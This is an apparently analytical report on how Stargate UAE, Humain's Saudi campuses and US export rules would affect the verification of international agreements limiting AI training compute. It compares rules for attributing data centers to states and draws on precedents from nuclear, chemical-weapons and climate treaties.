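# Gulf AI data centers and the verification of international AI agreements

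## Gulf AI campuses and the agreements that would have to cover them

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building some of the largest AI data centers outside the United States. Most of the chips in them will be American, as will some of the companies using those chips. The best-known project is Stargate UAE, a cluster of AI computers near Abu Dhabi with a planned power supply of 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Some researchers and politicians want the United States and China to agree to limit the training of AI models, because they fear what very capable systems could do. If the two countries signed such an agreement, how would a gigawatt of American chips in Abu Dhabi affect efforts to verify it?

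A Gulf data center does not belong to one country in any simple way. The host state, where the data center stands, controls the land, the power lines and physical access. The operator, the company that runs the computers, may neither own them nor be the customer who uses them. At Stargate UAE, the owner, operator and customer are three companies from two countries, and a fourth company supplies the chips. Data centers elsewhere in the Gulf states (the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council, here chiefly the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar) could have equally mixed arrangements.

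### Measuring a data center

Compute means either the processing capacity of AI chips or the amount of calculation done with them. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Speed is measured in operations per second, so a slow cluster can reach the same total as a fast one by running longer.

Because AI chips differ greatly in speed, analysts measure a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would have the same total processing speed. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a directory entry by the research institute Epoch AI last updated on November 18, 2026, estimates 253,000 H100-equivalents for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE and about 2.02 million for the full gigawatt. The entry also mentions reported export agreements that allow G42 (the Emirati company behind the project),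 Oracle, or both to acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. If 100,000 such chips filled the first 200 megawatts, each would be equivalent to about two and a half H100s.

Companies and newspapers mostly describe data centers by their electric power in megawatts (1,000 megawatts make a gigawatt). Power is only a rough guide to compute. An announced figure may cover the computers alone (IT power) or include cooling and other equipment, and announcements often don't specify which. Chips also improve from year to year. By Epoch AI's numbers, the first phase would hold about 1,270 H100-equivalents per megawatt and the following 800 megawatts about 2,210 per megawatt. A verifier who knew the power of the later buildings but assumed they held the same chips as the first phase would miss more than two fifths of their compute.

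The chips are mainly used to train AI models and to run them. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well on a vast stock of data and tasks. Running a finished model to answer questions or carry out work is called inference, and each request occupies only a few chips for a short time. *Stargate UAE G42 and OpenAI plan 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi*, an article in the trade publication Converge Digest, describes the site as a national platform for fast inference, scientific discovery and AI services. This is the builders' stated purpose, but the kind of chips they have ordered can also train models, so the site could switch to training without any change to the building.

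How much training could the site do? Epoch AI puts the full gigawatt at 4 × 10²¹ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format. The first phase would have about an eighth of that speed, or 5 × 10²⁰. No training run keeps its chips fully busy, so suppose it gets 30 percent of the maximum. American lawmakers have used 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold to pick out the largest models, and the first phase alone would get there in about eight days:

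10²⁶ ÷ (0.3 × 5 × 10²⁰ per second) ≈ 670,000 seconds

The same total would take about fifteen days in 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed of 8-bit. Using the full gigawatt, it could take roughly one day at 8 bits. If an agreement set its limit at that total, a forbidden run could start and finish between two monthly inspections.

### Three kinds of agreement

Proposals for limiting AI through compute come in three basic forms, and they would put very different demands on whoever had to check them.

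A *training cap* forbids training an AI model with more than a set amount of compute. The cap applies to the model wherever it is trained, so a verifier has to know of every site large enough to matter. The verifier also has to find out how the chips at each site were used over time, since a cluster can serve customers in March and train a model in April. Work on one model can also stretch over months or move between sites. If OpenAI did half of a training run in Texas and half in Abu Dhabi, each site might stay under the cap while the model exceeded it. The verifier would need records from both sites to add the two halves together.

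A *pause* is an agreed halt to training above a threshold, for a set time or until a condition is met. In the simplest version, operators switch off their chips, and verifiers can check this mostly by measuring electricity use and heat. A host government would probably not accept that for a data center its ministries and companies depend on. A more likely pause would stop only the training and let existing models run, so verifiers would have to determine whether active chips were training models or running existing ones. If the pause lasts until a condition is met, the parties would also need a way to decide when that has happened.

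An *inventory* is an agreed, checkable list of AI chips and data centers, with or without limits on them. It does not cover how the chips are used. The verifier has to confirm that the listed chips are at their listed locations and that nobody holds unlisted chips. The first task is tedious but feasible, while the second is much harder because no visit to a declared site can rule out an undeclared one. The parties would also have to set a minimum size so that the list doesn't include every university server room.

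Some kind of chip inventory probably has to come before a cap or a pause, since nobody can check what chips are doing without knowing where they are. Mistakes in an inventory are also easier to correct. If inspectors miscount the chips in a hall, the chips are usually still there to recount the next month, whereas a finished training run leaves behind little more than a file that fits on a few disks and logs that the operator keeps.

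### Stargate UAE

In May 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi of the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt "UAE-US" campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* announced a 1-gigawatt data center and said that G42 would lead a consortium of American partners. This data center, Stargate UAE, is named after Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank that builds AI infrastructure in the United States. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI presented the project as the first partnership in a program to help governments build their own AI capacity, and said that the UAE would invest in the American Stargate sites in return.

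Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, whose subsidiary Khazna Data Centers is developing the site. According to Converge Digest, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster jointly, Nvidia will supply its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, Cisco will provide networking and security, and SoftBank is a backer. Epoch AI names OpenAI as the user and G42 as the likely owner of the chips. Ownership is one of the first things an inspector would want to record, so it should concern treaty designers that outside analysts still have to infer it.

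OpenAI may not be the cluster's only user. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and other American companies in October 2025 about the rest of the campus, so inspectors might one day have to deal with several operators at one site.

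As of December 5, 2026, there appears to be no public report that the first 200-megawatt phase of Stargate UAE is running. The target has slipped at least once. In December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, promised it for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June 2026, it was expected before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). On October 26, EconoTimes reported in *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) that G42 still expected a start in 2026 but had given no day or month.

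Epoch AI lists the site as under construction, with a current capacity of zero, but also lists the first two buildings as "operational" on December 1, 2026. That date is a projection. Epoch AI's latest satellite image, from November 16, 2025, shows the two buildings partly complete, and the analysts extrapolated from the pace of a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which ran more than a year late. The image also predates the war with Iran, which began in February 2026 and led to changes in the first phase. It is quite possible that the buildings will start operating this month, but until someone announces or photographs the start, the 200 megawatts should be counted as capacity under construction.

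The remaining 800 megawatts are further off. G42 said in October 2025 that it expected to finish the gigawatt in three years (The National, *Stargate UAE progress*, 2025), which would mean late 2028. Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028, although its analysts saw no clear sign of a third building in the November 2025 image.

The other 4 gigawatts of the campus may never be built in one place. In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly redrawing the project (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four unnamed sources expected a network of data centers across the country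 to replace the single campus, and officials were considering underground halls, with the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. G42 responded that work was going to plan and that it kept the details under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to a decision, so its report is credible evidence only of intentions. Dispersal would still matter a great deal to a verifier, because a dozen smaller sites, some of them underground, would be much harder to inventory than one enormous campus in flat desert.

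### Saudi Arabia's projects

The Saudi counterpart of G42 is the AI company Humain. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns Humain, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) adds that the oil company Aramco has a 49 percent stake. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity in the kingdom and says it is on schedule despite the war, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah (الاقتصادية).

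The work under way is much smaller. Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, as MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported in September. In Riyadh, Humain had only reached the bidding stage in October. The estimated $1 billion contract is for a 100-megawatt site with an option to double it, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

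Humain's borrowing also shows the gap between its plans and its purchases. On November 8, 2026, it signed two loans with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund. According to Nexithon Technologies, the first, for up to $293 million, pays for chips that will draw about 25 megawatts, less than half a percent of the 6-gigawatt plan. The second, for up to $373 million, pays for substations and power lines that could one day supply a gigawatt. An inspector who watched only the substations would expect forty times as much compute as the first loan buys.

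Humain's largest recent chip announcement is a plan with Nvidia for up to 84 megawatts. That is about 27,000 chips, with the first deployments in the last quarter of 2026 and a newer generation in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The plan may overlap with the November loan and the sites above, so adding all these megawatts together would probably count some chips twice. Each figure describes capacity that is planned, tendered, financed or under construction, not chips in operation.

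The users are harder to identify than in Abu Dhabi. The National reported that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an American customer whom Humain has not named. The first customer for Humain's campus at Neom, the development zone that includes Oxagon, is Nebius, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Nebius is an Amsterdam-based cloud company that rents AI chips to other companies. A training run at Neom could therefore involve a Saudi state company, a Dutch tenant and that tenant's client in another country. DataVolt also plans to sell compute to customers abroad from its own $1 billion data center at Neom, as Martin (2026) describes in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*.

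### The American export rule of July 2026

Because the chips are American, US law governs who in the Gulf may receive them. It sorts countries into groups, which determine what exporters may ship without an individual license. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register by the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), changed the UAE's groups effective July 10, 2026. BIS moved the UAE out of D:3 and D:4, which carry restrictions on chemical and biological items and missile technology, and into A:5. Countries in A:5 have the broadest access to Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a standing permission to ship many sensitive goods, including military items, without a separate license. In the UAE, only approved recipients may use STA.

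A move to A:5 would normally have allowed advanced AI chips to be exported without a license as well. The rules formally require a license to send those chips anywhere in the world, but BIS enforces this only for certain D groups, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in group D:5, which includes China. BIS chose to keep enforcing the requirement for the UAE, so an exporter still needs a license to send advanced chips there, or to transfer them within the country, unless the final recipient and every end user are on a list of approved entities in a supplement to the rule.

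| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips without a license | Use of STA | Scope and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | Expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, X.AI | Yes | Yes | Includes their subsidiaries |
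| Everyone else | No | No | May ask BIS for approval, with a decision within 30 days |

G42, OpenAI and Oracle are on the list, so Nvidia can equip Stargate UAE without applying for licenses as long as those three are the only recipients and end users. The list does not name Khazna, the developer. It explicitly covers the American companies' subsidiaries, but the only G42 affiliate it mentions is G42 Cloud Technology. Khazna's absence may not matter if it provides only the building and the power. MGX, another Emirati company, is also absent, but BIS intends to look favorably on chip license applications that involve it. Even approved recipients remain subject to separate American restrictions on particular end uses and end users.

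The authorization for G42 and its AI subsidiary Core42 has a deadline of April 6, 2027. That date appears in both the preamble and the note beneath the table of approved Emirati companies, although some law firms have given it as April 10. According to the preamble, the companies will have to apply for approval like anyone else if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the deadline. The note, which is part of the regulation itself, does not include that condition. Under the note, the authorization lapses on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Becoming U.S. companies would therefore not be enough to keep the authorization, because BIS would still have to give notice.

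BIS also did not say whether becoming a US company would involve a new place of incorporation, a new headquarters or American owners. The answer would greatly affect an inventory that counted chips by their owner's nationality. If G42 does own the first phase's 253,000 H100-equivalents, a corporate filing could shift them from the Emirati total to the American one while the chips stayed where they were.

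These rules govern who may receive chips. They do not limit the size of the models that OpenAI or G42 may train with them, and the US government can change the rules on its own, as it did in July. The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI, but no countries have a binding agreement to limit AI compute.

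## Deciding which state a Gulf data center counts against

An international agreement on AI compute would bind states, so each data center it covered would have to be listed by a state, and a government would have to be responsible for what happened there. An attribution rule determines which one. Without such a rule, the UAE could list the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE because it is on Emirati land, and the United States could list it because American companies run it. The two lists would then total 4.04 million H100-equivalents, twice the 2.02 million that exist. It would be worse if each government assumed the other would list the site, because then neither would list it, and no state would be in breach if a forbidden training run took place there.

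General international law doesn't settle which of the two claims prevails. It gives a state authority over what happens on its land (the territorial principle) and over its own citizens and companies abroad (the nationality principle). Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that the host state, the operator's home state and the users' states can therefore all claim authority over one data center. They add that whether a claim amounts to control depends on enforcement power, existing agreements and the company's willingness to cooperate.

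Even a fully drafted treaty can leave unclear which state a data center counts against. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on large training runs. Each party would forbid runs above 10²⁴ FLOP by "any entity within its jurisdiction" and register every cluster in its jurisdiction larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The draft defines twenty terms, but not jurisdiction. The register would have to give the location, type and number of the chips, but not the names of their owner, operator or user. Under that wording, the UAE and the United States would each have good grounds for registering the Abu Dhabi site, but each could also argue that the other should register it.

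### One campus under five rules

A hypothetical campus similar to the finished Stargate UAE has 1 gigawatt of power and 2.02 million H100-equivalents. An Emirati company built it and owns its Nvidia chips, and an American company operates it. A French AI company rents a fifth of the capacity, and the American operator uses the rest for its own models. The French tenant is invented, but the plans for Stargate UAE allow for one. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the compute on the Abu Dhabi campus is for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, with checks on who their customers are.

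If the *host state* counts, the UAE declares all 2.02 million and is responsible for any forbidden run, whoever carries it out. This is the easiest rule to apply, because a building stands in one country, and it puts the duty on the government that can send in police or cut the power. But Emirati officials may not know what an American company is training inside. The rule is also easy to exploit if each country gets an allowance. An American company close to the American limit could build its next site in the Gulf and use the UAE's allowance instead, and a site in a country outside the agreement would not count at all. Each new host country also adds a government that has to join the agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that centralizing compute makes monitoring politically easier because fewer governments have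 to take part.

An *operator* rule would count the same campus against the United States, which would declare it and answer for it. The American government already has some of the necessary powers. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have laws compelling their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Their survey of 775 data center projects outside the United States also gives an idea of how much compute the rule would shift to the American total. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of investment value, which the researchers used as a rough proxy for compute. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the big Gulf announcements.

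For 36 percent of the value, however, they could not identify an operator. They also counted a company as an operator if it either ran the site or provided cloud services there, so one hall can easily have two operators. A company that wanted to leave the American list could let a Gulf partner sign as operator and stay on as the partner's contractor.

Under an *owner* rule, the campus counts against the UAE again, this time because an Emirati company bought the chips. The UAE would declare them and answer for their use even if they were in Texas. Ownership is documented in invoices, loans and audited accounts, and an owner can often stop a tenant by ending the lease. But an owner may do little more than provide the money, far from both the machines and the people using them. This is probably the easiest of the five rules to game, since a company can move its legal home to another country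 without moving any chips. It can also put the chips in one subsidiary and the building in another, so that each names the other as the owner of the data center.

A *supplier* rule would count the chips against the United States because Nvidia is American. The US government would have to declare Nvidia's chips all over the world and answer for a French company's training run on Emirati machines, with few means of enforcement beyond refusing more chips, repairs and software updates. An American government seems very unlikely to agree to that. The parties would also have to define a supplier, since Nvidia designs the chips in California but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. The rule could also fail when chips are resold, because the seller's records may stop at the first buyer. Those records would still be useful for checking other declarations. If Nvidia had shipped 2 million H100-equivalents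 to the UAE and the UAE declared 1.5 million, inspectors would know to ask about the other 500,000.

Under the *user* rule, the United States declares about 1.62 million H100-equivalents for the American company's models, France declares 0.40 million for its tenant, and each government answers for its own company's training. This suits a training cap, since a model's developer knows how much compute went into it across all sites. But the rule is a poor fit for an inventory, because customers can change from one month to the next, idle chips have no user, and the French government would have to vouch for machines in a building it has no right to enter. A developer could also get around the rule by renting through a subsidiary or reseller in a country outside the agreement.

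| State that counts | Entry for the example campus, in H100-equivalents | When chips count twice | When chips drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | UAE: 2.02 million | The United States also lists its companies' foreign sites | The UAE has not joined |
| Operator's home | US: 2.02 million | The French tenant runs its own servers, so France also lists 0.40 million | The company that signs as operator comes from a country outside the agreement |
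| Owner's home | UAE: 2.02 million | The owner leases the chips abroad, and both companies book them as assets | The owner moves its legal home outside the agreement |
| Supplier's home | US: 2.02 million | Taiwan also lists the chips as their manufacturer | A reseller buys them and keeps no records |
| User's home | US: 1.62 million; France: 0.40 million | The American cloud company and its French customer both list the rented fifth | Chips are idle, or the tenant comes from outside the agreement |

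The parties could use both rules, listing chips by host state and training runs by user, and then compare the two lists. In a 30-day month, 2.02 million H100-equivalents provide about 1.45 billion chip-hours. If users accounted for only 1.1 billion, inspectors could ask about the other 350 million. At 30 percent of the H100's maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic, those hours would provide about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for nearly four training runs at the 10²⁶ threshold. The gap might have an innocent explanation, such as repairs or a lack of customers, but inspectors would need both lists to find it.

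### If G42 becomes a US company

G42 may soon test the owner rule. Its license-free access to chips is due to lapse in April 2027, and its executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report described in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Another option is to set up a new company in the United States. G42 has made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks.

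For the example campus, a sale would change only the entry under the owner rule, where all 2.02 million H100-equivalents would count as American. Beyond this campus, any site that G42 operates itself would count as American under an operator rule, and any model it trains would count as American under a user rule.

All of this assumes that the parties agree on what makes a company American. A new Delaware company with only Emirati shareholders would pass a test based on place of incorporation but fail one based on majority ownership. If American buyers then bought 51 percent, the company would pass the ownership test, but its present managers in Abu Dhabi might still run it. If the parties divided the chips in proportion to shareholdings, the same sale would put 1.03 million on the American list and leave 0.99 million on the Emirati one.

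The governments would also have reasons to prefer one answer over another. Under a fixed ceiling on each country's compute, the United States would not want another two million H100-equivalents counted against it, but it might want them counted if future allowances depended on present stocks. China would have grounds to object to any total that a corporate filing could change. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and approval before any transfer of AI chips, but a share sale might escape that requirement because it moves no chips. The parties could extend the requirement to changes of ownership and control.

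### How older agreements assigned responsibility

Negotiators in other fields have dealt with the same problem in quite different ways. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has the widest reach. Under Article III, each state without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, whether within its territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere", so it can't escape them by moving the work abroad. As written, this could make two states responsible for one site, if one owned the land and the other controlled the work. For shipments, the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement prevents double counting by passing responsibility from exporter to importer "no later than the time at which the nuclear material reaches its destination". A similar clause for chips would keep those in transit from appearing on two states' lists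 or on none.

American computers in Abu Dhabi more closely resemble the American missiles that were once based in Western Europe. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Each was responsible for its own missiles wherever they were based, and each could carry out inspections "within the territories of basing countries". Because the European hosts were not parties to the treaty, the United States signed a separate agreement with Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany to let Soviet inspectors in. Under an equivalent arrangement for Stargate UAE, the United States would declare the computers and the UAE would promise to give inspectors access.

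The INF arrangement left a gap that would probably recur in the Gulf. West Germany owned 72 Pershing 1a missiles, and the United States held their warheads. Because the missiles belonged to neither superpower, the treaty did not cover them, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl had to promise separately to scrap them. Chips that an Emirati company owned and operated for itself would likewise fall outside an agreement between only the United States and China. In the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia avoided the question of which state to count foreign-based weapons against by agreeing that strategic arms "shall not be based outside the national territory of each Party". A similar rule for AI would mean closing American-run sites in the Gulf or never opening them.

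The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 deliberately has two states report some of the same weapons. Each state declares the chemical weapons it owns and those in any place under its control. It also reports weapons on its territory that are "owned and possessed by another State" and held in places the other state controls. Inspectors can then compare the two reports on the same stockpile. An AI inventory could work the same way, provided that only one of the two reports counted toward the total.

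National greenhouse gas inventories assign emissions by territory. Under the 2006 guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a country counts emissions "within national territory and offshore areas over which the country has jurisdiction". An American-owned refinery in Abu Dhabi therefore adds to the Emirati figure. Each ton is normally counted in only one country, so the national totals can be added together. However, a country can lower its figure by letting its factories move abroad and importing what they make, much as an AI company could move its training to the Gulf. Emissions from fuel for international flights and shipping do not fit within a single territory, and countries report them separately, outside their national totals. The drafters of an AI agreement would have to avoid leaving training runs that span several countries out of national totals in the same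 way.

### Location and headquarters in US export law

Licensing under American export law already depends on both a chip's destination and the nationality of the company receiving it. Since November 2023, the headquarters test has covered Chinese companies and their subsidiaries abroad. BIS caused some confusion in May 2025 when it stopped enforcing parts of a later, broader rule. On May 31, 2026, it confirmed that the headquarters requirement still applied worldwide, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Nvidia therefore needs a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi, just as it would to supply the parent in Shanghai.

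In the UAE, the ultimate-parent test applies in addition to the location test and the list of approved recipients. Treaty drafters could borrow this test, since exporters and their lawyers already trace chains of ownership to apply it. But they could not let the tests overlap as the export rules do, because a data center that met two tests would have its chips listed in two inventories. Overlap is harmless in export licensing because an exporter whose shipment meets two tests still just applies for a license.

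### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center, or a marked-off part of one, in which a foreign country's law governs the data. Estonia pioneered the idea in 2017, when Luxembourg agreed to treat premises on its territory that hold Estonian government data as inviolable. Saudi Arabia proposed a much broader version in April 2025 with its draft Global AI Hub Law. The draft had not become law by May 2026, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

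The draft would create three types of hub, which CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) compares. A foreign government would run a private hub for its own use, and the two countries would settle by treaty the immunities for its staff, premises and equipment. In an extended hub, a company would host data and services under the law of a foreign state that had signed such a treaty. A virtual hub would belong to a service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia, and foreign law would apply only to its customers' content. The courts and authorities of a country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated would have "exclusive jurisdiction" over that content, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law*.

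A private hub would come closest to placing the site itself under a foreign state's law. Its immunities could keep out international inspectors as well as the Saudi police, unless the treaty between the two countries provided for inspections. The draft does not make clear whether an extended hub would have the same privileges. In a virtual hub, the building, the chips and the power supply would remain under Saudi law. But customer content includes software and data, so it might well include a model in training. Saudi Arabia could then declare the chips while only a foreign court had authority over the training run.

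Saudi Arabia's Council of Ministers could also end any hub arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations broke down. Given that power, Saudi Arabia could hardly deny that the site was under its jurisdiction or control. Pinsent Masons puts the transition period at 120 days or longer. For private and extended hubs, the treaty with the guest country would determine how long the privileges lasted, according to Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law*. If Saudi Arabia ended an arrangement, an inventory that assigned the hub to the guest country might need correcting within a few months.

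In Abu Dhabi, G42 has sold Digital Embassies since January 2026, promising governments full legal authority over their data and systems wherever the hardware is located (G42, 2026). G42 can include that promise in a contract, but only the UAE can exempt a site from Emirati law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors* explains that customers like such arrangements because they keep data accessible to the home regulator but not to the host government. If data centers counted against the host state, its government would be responsible for computers it could not access. The data embassy agreement would therefore need a clause on inspections. The World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain already list access rights and audits among the points for governments to negotiate, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain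 white paper* (2026).

### Making host and operator jointly responsible

The main argument for holding both governments responsible for an American-operated data center in the UAE is that neither could do everything an agreement would require on its own. The UAE can admit inspectors and cut the power, but it may not be able to find out what the chips are computing. The United States can order the American operator to hand over its logs, but it can't order Emirati guards to open a gate for a Chinese inspector.

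The objection to holding both states responsible is that each would blame the other. Suppose inspectors wait ten days to enter a data center in Abu Dhabi, then find signs of a forbidden training run and no logs. The UAE replies that an American company was in charge of the logs. The United States replies that the Emirati authorities caused the delay, during which anyone could have wiped the disks. Both answers are plausible, so China, which asked for the inspection, cannot hold either state to account. Two friendly governments with money in the same project might even prefer to leave responsibility unclear.

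Space law offers one solution. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, states that launch an object together are "jointly and severally liable" for the damage it causes, so the injured state can claim the full amount from any of them. A state that only provides the launch site counts as a participant. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, the launching states choose one of themselves to register the object. Under similar rules, a data center in Abu Dhabi would appear once in the inventory, but two governments would each have to answer the whole complaint.

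The precedent is weaker than it looks, though. The only formal claim under the Liability Convention, which Canada made after a Soviet satellite crashed there in 1978, involved a single launching state, so the joint liability rule is untested. Two governments can also split damages more easily than the loss of a compute allowance, and the United States would probably refuse to accept full liability for a mistake by Emirati guards.

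It would be more practical to give each government its own duties and treat failure in any of them as a breach. The UAE would have to register the chips, admit inspectors within a fixed time and cut the power if the agreement required it. The United States would have to make the operator preserve its logs and declare its training runs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation, and that the other parties may also presume the refusal conceals something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. With separate duties, neither government could clear itself by blaming the other. In the example, the ten-day wait would be an Emirati breach and the missing logs an American one, whether or not the forbidden run took place.

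If a training run broke the cap even though both governments had met their separate duties, the agreement would need a default state for the run to count against. The best candidate is the home state of the company that trained the model, because it can order that company to stop using the model wherever the copies are. A run on the rented fifth of the example campus would therefore count against France.

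## Whether Gulf states join singly, as a bloc or not at all

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, none of these duties would bind the UAE without its consent, so the United States and China can't promise each other access to a data center in Abu Dhabi. The UAE could accept the whole agreement, accept it through the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), accept only the parts that concern data centers on its soil, or stay out and leave the matter to the United States.

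### Four forms of membership

Inspectors would gain the most if the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar each joined as a *full party*. They could follow up a tip about an undeclared data hall anywhere in those countries, and each government would have to make its own companies comply abroad as well. Gulf investors are now funding a lot of computing elsewhere. AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* (2026) describes a plan by the Emirati company MGX and two French partners for up to 3 gigawatts of AI campuses in France, and an Emirati investment package in Germany that includes about 1 gigawatt of data centers. As a full party, the UAE might have to report its companies' stakes in both. In return, each Gulf government could obstruct the agreement in the ways members usually can, such as delaying ratification or objecting to particular inspectors. If amendments needed unanimity, it could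 also stop the others from lowering a cap on the size of training runs when better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous.

If the *GCC joined as one party*, the verifier would receive a single declaration for all six states. Moving chips from Riyadh to Abu Dhabi wouldn't change the declared total, and the GCC would be responsible for a training run split between the two cities. But a GCC signature would achieve little unless the organization gained new powers. Under its charter, substantive decisions need the unanimous approval of the members voting, so Kuwait could block a rule that mattered only to the UAE. The secretariat in Riyadh can't order an Emirati company to admit inspectors. A state that left the GCC might also take its data centers out of the agreement, unless it had signed separately.

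A *site protocol* would bind the host only for data centers on its territory, like the agreement the European hosts signed for INF inspections. The UAE would accept a host's duties, such as admitting inspectors, but not a limit on Emirati AI research or a share of the agreement's budget. The verifier would get what it most needs from a host, probably years sooner than through full accession. The protocol would be weak if it listed only the present campus, because the UAE could then spread its computers across the country and inspectors would have no right to visit the new halls. A clause covering every site above a set size would help, though the host could still keep inspectors from searching for undeclared sites.

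With *no membership*, the United States would be responsible for the sites as supplier and operator. It could attach conditions to chip licenses and demand the operators' logs. AGSI notes that American conditions on the hardware already restrict whom Gulf data centers can serve. This arrangement could start quickly because no Gulf state would have to sign anything new. The verifier would get shipping records and operators' data, but the UAE could refuse every inspector without breaching any obligation. American authority would be weak at a site that an Emirati company ran for itself, and weaker still if the chips were Chinese.

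A site protocol looks like the best first step for Stargate UAE. Full membership is worth the longer negotiation mainly if the Gulf states start training their own large models or build undeclared sites.

### Euratom: inspectors with a court behind them

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, has checked civilian nuclear material in its member states since the late 1950s. Operators send accounts of their nuclear material to the European Commission, whose inspectors visit the plants and compare the accounts with what is there. Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty gives those inspectors access "at all times" to places, data and people. If a state or company resists, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president has three days to decide. The Commission can also punish a company directly, including by putting it under outside administration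 for up to four months.

When negotiators drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom would in effect be inspecting itself. The compromise let states conclude safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) either individually or together. Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons signed a joint agreement with the IAEA in 1973. Under it, the European Commission collects the operators' reports and passes them on, and the IAEA makes its own measurements and draws its own conclusions. For years, Euratom and IAEA inspectors often did the same work side by side. In 1992 the two bodies agreed to share equipment and laboratories and stop duplicating tasks, which let the IAEA spend fewer inspection days in Europe.

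Because both the states and Euratom signed, each state was bound in its own right. A Gulf agreement could copy that, so a state that left the bloc would still be bound. The Commission's power over companies would be much harder to copy, since the GCC has neither an equivalent executive nor a standing court. The timing is also discouraging, because the joint agreement did not enter into force until 1977, almost nine years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, even though Euratom's inspectors were already at work.

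### ABACC: two rivals inspecting each other

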